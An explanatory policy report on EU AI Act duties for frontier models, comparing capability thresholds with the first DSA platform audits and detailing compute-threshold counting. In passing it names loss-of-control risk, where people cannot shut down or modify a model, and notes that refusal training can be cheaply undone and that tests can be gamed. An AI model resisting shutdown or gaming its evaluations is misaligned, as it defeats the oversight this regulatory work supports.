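# Do capability thresholds give audits of frontier AI models definite criteria?

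## The EU rules for the most capable AI models and who checks them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the company behind it must take further steps, such as running more tests, adding safeguards or holding back the release. One threshold might be the ability to guide a person without laboratory training through making a biological weapon. AI companies began setting such thresholds for themselves in 2023. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places special duties on providers of the most capable models, and the code of practice that providers may sign to show that they meet those duties calls for measurable thresholds. In principle, an outside auditor could therefore compare a model's test results with the threshold and tell whether the model has reached it. The first auditors of large online platforms had to check compliance with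 much vaguer duties.

### Models, systemic risk and the four duties

Most of the Act deals with AI systems, which are finished applications such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, an example from the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act describes as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The rules apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, counts the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic among those in scope.

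According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. A chatbot that misstates train times does not pose systemic risk, for example, because weaker models make the same mistake. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably damage public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, the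 harm must be able to spread at scale through the firms and users that depend on the model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add other models by decision.

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four further duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Finally,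 they must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure, because a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers in which its training is stored, can run it without any of the provider's safeguards.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act left these four duties unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the same text, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from development. It is not obvious from the wording how the two provisions together apply to a model still in training.

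Article 55 describes what is sufficient in terms such as "state of the art" and "adequate". It does not specify how much risk is too much, or which score on which test should cause concern. The code of practice provides the detail.

### What signing the Code does and does not prove

The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), here called "the Code", sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary. Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard exists, and the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, regard the Code as adequate for that purpose, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A provider that does not sign has to show "alternative adequate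 means" of compliance and justify them to the Commission. A provider that signs the code of practice but opts out of a chapter cannot rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the duties in that chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the code.

Following the Code gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which would create a legal presumption of conformity for the duties it covered. According to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could in principle follow every measure and still breach Article 55, while a company that never signed could be fully compliant. Anyone checking a signatory therefore has to judge separately whether the company did what the Code asks and whether it obeyed the law.

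### The Code's cycle, from Framework to Model Report

The first seven commitments form a cycle that a signatory must complete at least once before it puts a model on the market. Between full cycles, the signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as each time training passes a certain amount of computation.

The cycle starts with the Framework, a document in which the provider explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk across its models. It contains the provider's criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the safeguards it expects to need at each level of risk, and its estimates of when it will build a model more dangerous than any it already has. It also lists who in the company is responsible for what. The provider must approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five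 business days of approval.

Next the provider identifies the risks. Part of this is an open search through possible harms to health, safety, security, rights and society. The other part is fixed, because Samwald and colleagues specify four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps to cause an attack or accident, for instance by lowering the barriers for a malicious beginner;
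- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities;
- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

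For each risk, the provider writes and analyses scenarios of how the harm could happen. It collects information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents, expert interviews and forecasts. It also tests the model, traces the steps by which the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical". After release, the provider keeps monitoring how people use the model and what it turns out to be able to do.

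The next step is the acceptance decision, on which the rest of the cycle depends. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must have defined systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk described at least in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the current model has reached. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers do not suit. The provider compares its findings with these criteria, allows a safety margin for error, and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they all are. The provider therefore applies criteria it wrote itself, though it must justify them in the Framework.

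If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, it has to reduce the risk before proceeding. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, limit access to vetted customers, tighten security around the weights, or keep the model off the market. It then identifies and analyses the risks again and decides whether they are now acceptable.

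The provider documents all of this in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time of release. A provider acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It must also include the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Providers must generally update the report every six months for their most capable models. The public sees only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

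The three remaining commitments concern responsibilities within the company, incident reporting and record-keeping. The Code's most exact requirements are its deadlines for reporting incidents. After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a provider must make a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Except in exceptional circumstances, for which the Code makes an allowance, an outsider with the relevant records could check compliance by counting days.

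### Evaluation, audit and supervision

An evaluation is a test of a model. If a model solves 40% of a set of laboratory problems in virology, that figure is an evaluation result, and it describes the model under the conditions of the test. An audit compares what the provider did with stated criteria. The auditor checks whether the provider chose a suitable test, ran it in the way it had promised in its Framework, and acted on the 40% as it had said it would. A good evaluation can be part of the evidence for an audit, but it cannot replace one, because a provider can test a model competently and then ignore the result.

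The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management, and must be free from its control in reaching their conclusions. They must get adequate time, for which Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days in most cases, and, as appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A provider can go without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

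The Code is much looser on audits. Someone in the company must assure the board, or a similar body, that risk management is adequate, but outside assurance is required only "as appropriate". At least every 12 months, signatories must also review whether their Framework is still suitable and whether they have kept to it. An auditor would ask the same questions, but here the provider answers them about itself. Article 55 of the Act does not require an annual independent audit, whereas the EU's rules for the largest online platforms do. For providers of AI models, "audit" therefore has to cover external evaluation of the model, audits that a provider commissions voluntarily, and official checks.

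Official supervision carries legal force. The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added the practical arrangements in July 2026. Access can extend to the model's weights and everything the provider's own employees can access, and the Commission can have the provider switch off logging that would record what the official testers do. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider broke the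 Act.

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories to the Code that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, withholding information or refusing access to a model. When it sets the amount, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code.

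The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act only if it finds that the provider did so intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company facing a penalty of that size has good reason to contest what the rules required of it. If an incident report is late, the Commission can point to the date it was due. If the dispute is over the provider's decision to accept a model's risk, the evidence is a Framework that the provider wrote, test results that the provider mostly produced, and a Model Report arguing that the risk is acceptable. The question is whether these give a checker a definite criterion to apply.

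## What a definite audit criterion is, with the first platform audits as an example

### What accountants ask of a criterion

Accountants have long had to decide when a criterion is good enough to audit against. Most of the platform audits discussed below followed IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Under this standard, an auditor should accept a job only if the criteria are suitable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains the five characteristics that make criteria suitable. Relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help the report's readers make decisions. Complete criteria omit nothing that could affect the conclusion. Reliable criteria allow similarly qualified auditors to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.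 Neutral criteria lead to unbiased conclusions, and understandable criteria lead to conclusions that readers can follow.

In this report, a criterion is definite if it is fixed in advance and competent independent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. This is a stricter form of the reliability requirement. Suppose a platform must acknowledge every report of illegal content within 24 hours. Two auditors with the same server logs would count the same number of late acknowledgements, but they might disagree about whether three in ten thousand amount to a breach. The rule therefore also needs a tolerance, which auditors call a materiality threshold. Both the deadline and the tolerance have to be set beforehand, because anyone who sets them after seeing the logs can choose numbers that give the answer they prefer.

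A definite criterion can still be a bad one. A rule that every risk assessment must run to at least fifty pages is definite, but it has nothing to do with whether the platform is safe.

ISAE 3000 also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state whether the company complied. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a breach. EU law requires reasonable assurance for platform audits. But if the criterion is unclear, an auditor could read every document a company holds and still not know how good its safeguards have to be.

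### Three problems that people call vagueness

Sometimes the criterion itself is unclear. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to inform the authorities "promptly" when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Two auditors looking at the same timestamps could disagree about whether a report sent after twelve hours was prompt.

In other cases the criterion is clear, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the company meets it. The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, in 2024 and asked for these documents several times without getting them. In the published report, X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI called the duty "a binary requirement" but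 recorded no conclusion. Yet FTI wrote in the report's opening summary that X does not preserve the documents, which amounts to a finding of non-compliance.

A criterion can also be definite because the audited company set it. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a review of most of the first reports, Facebook defines this as at least seven infringements in a year and blocks such users for 24 hours in the country concerned. An auditor can easily count infringements, but the count can't show whether the threshold is too lenient, and Holznagel found it surprisingly friendly to offenders.

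Each problem needs its own remedy. Better wording or official guidance can clarify an unclear threshold, and more access and testing can strengthen weak evidence. If the problem is that the company chose the threshold, someone else has to choose it or at least be able to overrule the choice. Putting a number on a threshold helps only with clarity.

### The platform duties and the rules for auditing them

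The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks. They must consider how their recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices affect each risk.

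Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" tailored to the risks they found. It lists eleven kinds of measure, such as changing the design of the service, testing its algorithms or verifying users' ages, but only as things that mitigation "may include, where applicable". It does not specify how far the measures must reduce a risk.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether it complied. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed procedure. Before the audit begins, the platform sends the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" this information, sets a materiality threshold in words or numbers, and designs the procedures without interference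 from the platform. For every duty, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, defined as "high but not absolute": positive (the platform complied), positive with comments (it complied but could improve), or negative (it did not comply). An auditor who cannot reach that level of assurance must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

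Under the regulation, if a platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor wants to remark on them, the conclusion should be positive with comments. Read literally, this means a platform that meets a lax benchmark passes and gets some advice. For mitigation, the auditor is to judge whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform dealt with the risk before and after it introduced them. The comparison gives the auditor something to examine, but the test still repeats the wording of Article 35.

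The European Commission wrote in its explanatory memorandum that it wanted "the highest level of rigor and depth" from these audits.

### What the first auditors did

Nineteen services published their first risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024), and the audit reports came out at about the same time. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which includes audits that KPMG conducted, found that auditors' conclusions on individual duties were positive in 72% of cases, positive with comments in 17% and negative in 11%. The overall opinions are less informative, because one failed duty is enough to make them negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital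 Services Act's first risk assessments* reported that every firm except Wikipedia got a negative overall opinion, while KPMG put the share of negative opinions at 84%.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all nineteen reports on the systemic risk duties. X was the only service with a negative conclusion under Articles 34 and 35. Auditors declined to reach a conclusion on AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The other fourteen services passed, with or without comments.

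The comments were mostly about paperwork. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for instance, all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. According to Albert, they did not suggest that the companies should have assessed any particular feature before launching it. To do that, they would have had to decide what a "critical impact" is.

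The auditors generally left such decisions to the platforms. When EY audited Facebook, it used the text of the law as its audit criteria and, where Meta had defined a term, added what it called "Management's definition". Their contract said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance in the report where EY had interpreted the law itself or called Meta's reading insufficient. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) likewise makes Google's management responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". EY declined to give any assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. It also warned readers that choosing different but acceptable benchmarks "can result in materially different measurements", which means that the criteria were not definite.

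KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that many platforms had set themselves benchmarks that were ambiguous or hard to audit.

#### The audit that X failed

FTI applied the same wording more critically in its audit report on X. On Article 34, it found that X's risk assessment often lowered risk ratings without giving a reason. For the sale of illegal goods, X listed five risks and five controls, did not link any control to a particular risk, and then halved the risk rating. Even without a precise definition of "systemic risk", a reader can see that an explanation is missing.

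FTI assessed X's mitigation against the measures listed in Article 35, one at a time. It found X fully compliant on two, partly compliant on four and non-compliant on two, and reached no conclusion on another two. That makes ten measures, although the article lists eleven. FTI also treated the list as a checklist, while the law presents it as a set of options. FTI's main objection was that X judged its safeguards only by how much prohibited content users reported after X's own systems had missed it. X therefore could not show that its measures reduced risk. FTI also objected that X checked users' ages only by asking them.

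These are reasonable criticisms, but FTI did not say what would have been enough. Where the report must state the audit criteria and materiality threshold, FTI listed its sources of evidence, such as interviews and internal documents, and it gave almost the same list for other duties. It also handled missing assurance inconsistently. It failed X on mitigation because it could not satisfy itself that X knew how well its controls worked, but it recorded no conclusion when it could not verify that X had kept its documents. Under the delegated regulation, a negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the company did not comply, so doubt about whether it complied is not enough.

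A year later, one of FTI's passes came into question too. Article 39 of the DSA requires a public database of advertisements with a "searchable and reliable tool". FTI had found X's database overly challenging for the average user to search, but had still concluded "positive with comments". In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three infringements, one of which concerned the advertising database. The full text of the decision, which the US House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026, has a section on X's claim about the independent audit's conclusions. The Commission may well have had evidence that FTI lacked, so the two verdicts may not rest on the same facts. Still, FTI's pass did not settle whether X's database was "searchable", even though that is a far more concrete criterion than "proportionate".

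#### Where auditors gave no verdict

The Commission was investigating all four services that received no conclusion on systemic risk. An industry group that includes the big accounting firms had advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty under Commission investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. For Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on fourteen provisions, including the main duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the audit's conclusions showed full compliance, a figure that excludes provisions on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

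Holznagel argues that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. FTI reached conclusions on X's systemic risk duties while the Commission was investigating them, so the other auditors could presumably have done so too.

### What the second round changed

The services published a second round of reports in November 2025. Across the 23 reports KPMG analysed, the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, and the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The risk assessments had become more systematic, but mitigation was still one of the duties on which auditors most often added comments. KPMG attributed this to the "broad and subjective interpretation" of Articles 34 and 35 and called for more guidance.

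KPMG's charts allow a comparison between duties that differ in how much they leave to judgement:

| Duty in the DSA | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Mitigate the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify users of decisions on reported content, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

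The last row shows that auditors were willing to fail the companies that paid them. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report content, without undue delay, what it decided and how they can contest the decision. An auditor can see when the notice is missing or doesn't mention a way to appeal. On mitigation, where auditors have much less they can check directly, 73% of the conclusions were some form of pass. Pass rates cannot rule out that platforms are simply worse at sending notices than at reducing risk.

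The audits of X and Wikipedia show how hard it is to interpret a change of verdict. X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, whose *Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation, as Albert points out, and X had no negative conclusions on individual duties that year. Wikipedia kept the same auditor. It was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round, but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. In each case the service might have changed its conduct or the auditors might have applied a different standard, and definite criteria would let a reader tell which.

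For the protection of children, official guidance has started to provide a criterion that the platforms did not set themselves. The DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect children, and the Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. KPMG expects the guidelines to become the main benchmark for that duty from the 2025/2026 audits.

### Were the duties at fault, or the audits?

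One explanation for the weak results is that the duties gave auditors no definite criteria to apply. Albert notes that the systemic risk duties are new and have "no settled benchmarks". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) notes that the DSA also does not specify how much evidence is enough. The delegated regulation requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leaves the rest largely to professional judgement. The table fits this explanation, since the same firms, under the same rules, gave much more clear-cut answers about keeping documents than about reducing risk.

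The other explanation is that the audits were badly designed and timidly carried out. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on narrower duties, such as the ban on showing children advertisements based on profiling, and even there found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They trace the problem to financial auditing, where it is usually enough to check that a control exists and works on the day. That check is not enough for a recommender system, which, unlike a ledger, behaves differently from one user to the next. They cite research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor would not find this by reading the company's documentation, but might by setting up test accounts and recording what they are shown.

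Holznagel also blames the auditors. He thinks anyone hired to assess compliance with a law has to interpret it. He takes the regulation's reference to the platform's benchmarks to be about using compatible measurements, not about adopting the platform's reading of its own duties. He points out that FTI applied the requirement of "clear, plain, intelligible" terms and conditions by running readability tests and naming them. Auditors could also have sent platforms a large batch of test reports about illegal content, as evaluators did under an earlier German law. CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* found evidence that some auditors had looked at accuracy rates for detecting illegal content, but mainly to check other duties. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, derived four benchmarks from the text of Articles 34 and 35 when they reviewed the second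 round of risk assessments.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor also has a financial reason to avoid criticizing it. After a critical report, X hired a different auditor.

Poor audit design seems the better explanation for the skipped provisions and the thin testing, since nothing in Article 35 required either. But it does not explain FTI's report. FTI was willing to fail its client and to reach conclusions during an investigation, yet it still could not say how much mitigation would have been enough. Holznagel accepts that audits might become more subjective if auditors interpreted the law for themselves, and compares them to lower courts that rule differently on the same question. He sees this as an advantage because it would help people work out what the law should require. That may be so, but a criterion is not definite if good auditors are expected to disagree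 about it. Readers would have learned much more about the platforms from better audits, but the meaning of "proportionate" would have been no more precise.

Making everything definite also has drawbacks. Solarova and colleagues warn that heavy standardisation could produce rigid rules that do not suit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. A company that knows the exact test can also tailor its system to pass it.

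Which explanation is right matters for AI models because measurable thresholds could remove much of the problem if vague duties were its main cause. But if the audits were the cause, the same firms could check a precise threshold just as superficially, by confirming that the provider has a document with a number in it.

### The argument for capability thresholds

Suppose the provider of the model in the earlier example, which solves 40% of a set of virology laboratory problems, had announced beforehand that it would give only vetted customers access to any model that scored above 35%. To check whether the provider kept its word, an auditor needs the score, the threshold and the list of customers. The auditor doesn't have to decide what is proportionate, and two auditors with the same records would reach the same answer.

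This is the attraction of the Code's measurable systemic risk tiers. Put generally, the argument is that capability thresholds give auditors definite criteria because five things are true:

1. It is settled which models the duties cover. Without this, a provider can dispute whether there is anything to audit. The DSA does fairly well here, since it counts users and the Commission then names the services.

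2. The wording of the threshold allows a test result to fall clearly on one side. "More than 35% on this set of problems" does. "Provides meaningful help to a beginner" may not, unless the provider says how it will measure help and how much is meaningful.

3. The auditor can trust the test result. A score of 30% is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. If they did not, the auditor has a clear line and weak evidence, like FTI with the missing documents.

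4. What must follow when a model crosses the threshold is determinate. Restricting access to vetted customers is something an auditor can check. If the provider only has to add "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor faces much the same difficulty as with Article 35 of the DSA.

5. Someone other than the provider can settle disputes. Otherwise, the provider can set the threshold at 90%, or decide for itself that a score of 36% was within the margin of error, and an auditor can do little more than add comments.

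The argument needs all five premises. A precise threshold is of little use to an auditor if the test was weak, and even a rigorous test does little good if nobody knows what the provider should have done about the result. The following sections examine each premise.

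## Which models are covered: the compute presumption and "high-impact capabilities"

The argument for definite criteria first assumes that everyone can tell which models the duties cover. For online platforms, the DSA settles this by counting monthly users. The AI Act counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for a broader legal test that compares the model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The count and the test do not always produce the same result.

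### How a model comes under the duties

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it can turn out to lack them. Models trained with less compute can also have high-impact capabilities.

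A provider whose model passes the figure must notify the Commission within two weeks, and this duty can arise before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that because providers plan their computing in advance, they should estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds the figure. If the estimate is lower, they have to keep monitoring, because later fine-tuning adds to the total. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached it. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

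In its notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risks, but it must supply evidence. This might be benchmark results (scores on standard sets of test questions) well below those of the leading models, or forecasts of such results if the model is unfinished. The Commission considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, taking into account how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because in its view the model still poses the risks that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

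The Commission can also designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the size or quality of the training data, the amount of computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and individuals use the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the annex gives no weights for combining the criteria. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

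The July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. An auditor who finds a model on such a list does not have to calculate its training compute to establish that it is covered.

The European Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Recital 111 of the Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for adjusting the figure as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and for supplementing it with capability benchmarks. The Commission's FAQ still gave the figure as 10^25 in April 2026.

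### Counting the operations

For large language models of the most common design, the guidelines approximate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes in training. The 6 reflects the work done for each parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

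Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, almost four times the threshold of 10^25. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

A provider can instead calculate compute from its hardware records, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission assumes in one example that an H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and achieves half of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days. At 40% utilisation they would need 29 days, so an auditor would want to see the utilisation logs.

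Deciding which operations to count is harder. The guidelines' general rule is to include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This covers computation that directly updates the model's parameters and computation used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider throws away. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the operations for all 100. If it builds on the weights of existing models, it adds the computation used to train those models.

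The provider need not count the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments or generating publicly accessible synthetic data. It also need not count the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during training, or any larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

The guidelines accept an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported number. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so the model could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. The margin exists largely because providers have to make estimates before training is complete. After training, an auditor with the logs can narrow it considerably, and if the logged total is 1.1 × 10^25, the provider has to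 notify the Commission whatever its earlier estimate.

The margin doesn't matter for the largest models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 floating-point operations, 46 times the 10^25 threshold.

#### Models that another company modifies

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this large.

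If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B therefore becomes a provider if it cannot find out or estimate that amount, but not if it can.

The one-third rule is easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. Someone can use a tiny fraction of that computation to undo much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts on how to classify models. One proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour.

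### Capabilities that the count leaves out

Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability with much less compute. Suppose a developer has the 405-billion-parameter model write one trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text requires only the prediction step, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10^12, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If this text is part of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a 70-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still under the threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model do not count.

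A possible counter-argument is that the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. But they also mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. A provider could say that its distilled model is new and below the compute threshold, while an auditor could say that it is a version of a model already covered.

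In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This computation should count under the general rule, but the formula 6 × P × D fits it badly because the model may generate many long attempts for each update. A provider would have to count those separately or use its hardware records. The total is also a poor measure of what the model learned. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks may improve a model's hacking ability more than training on web pages with the same number of operations.

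Operations after training do not count toward the threshold. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and more computation at this stage can improve their answers. Epoch AI normally estimates undisclosed training computation from benchmark scores, but not for reasoning models, whose scores also reflect computation at run time.

If a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations is as capable as the most advanced models, it has high-impact capabilities by definition, and according to the guidelines its provider must comply from the moment it reaches that level. But until the Commission adds other benchmarks, the guidelines require notification only when a model passes one of the compute thresholds. The provider would therefore have to meet all the other obligations without having to tell the Commission about the model, and would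 have to determine for itself whether the model was among the most advanced.

### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. The newest entries in its count date from mid-2025. It thought another 22 models were probably below that threshold but could not rule out that they were above it.

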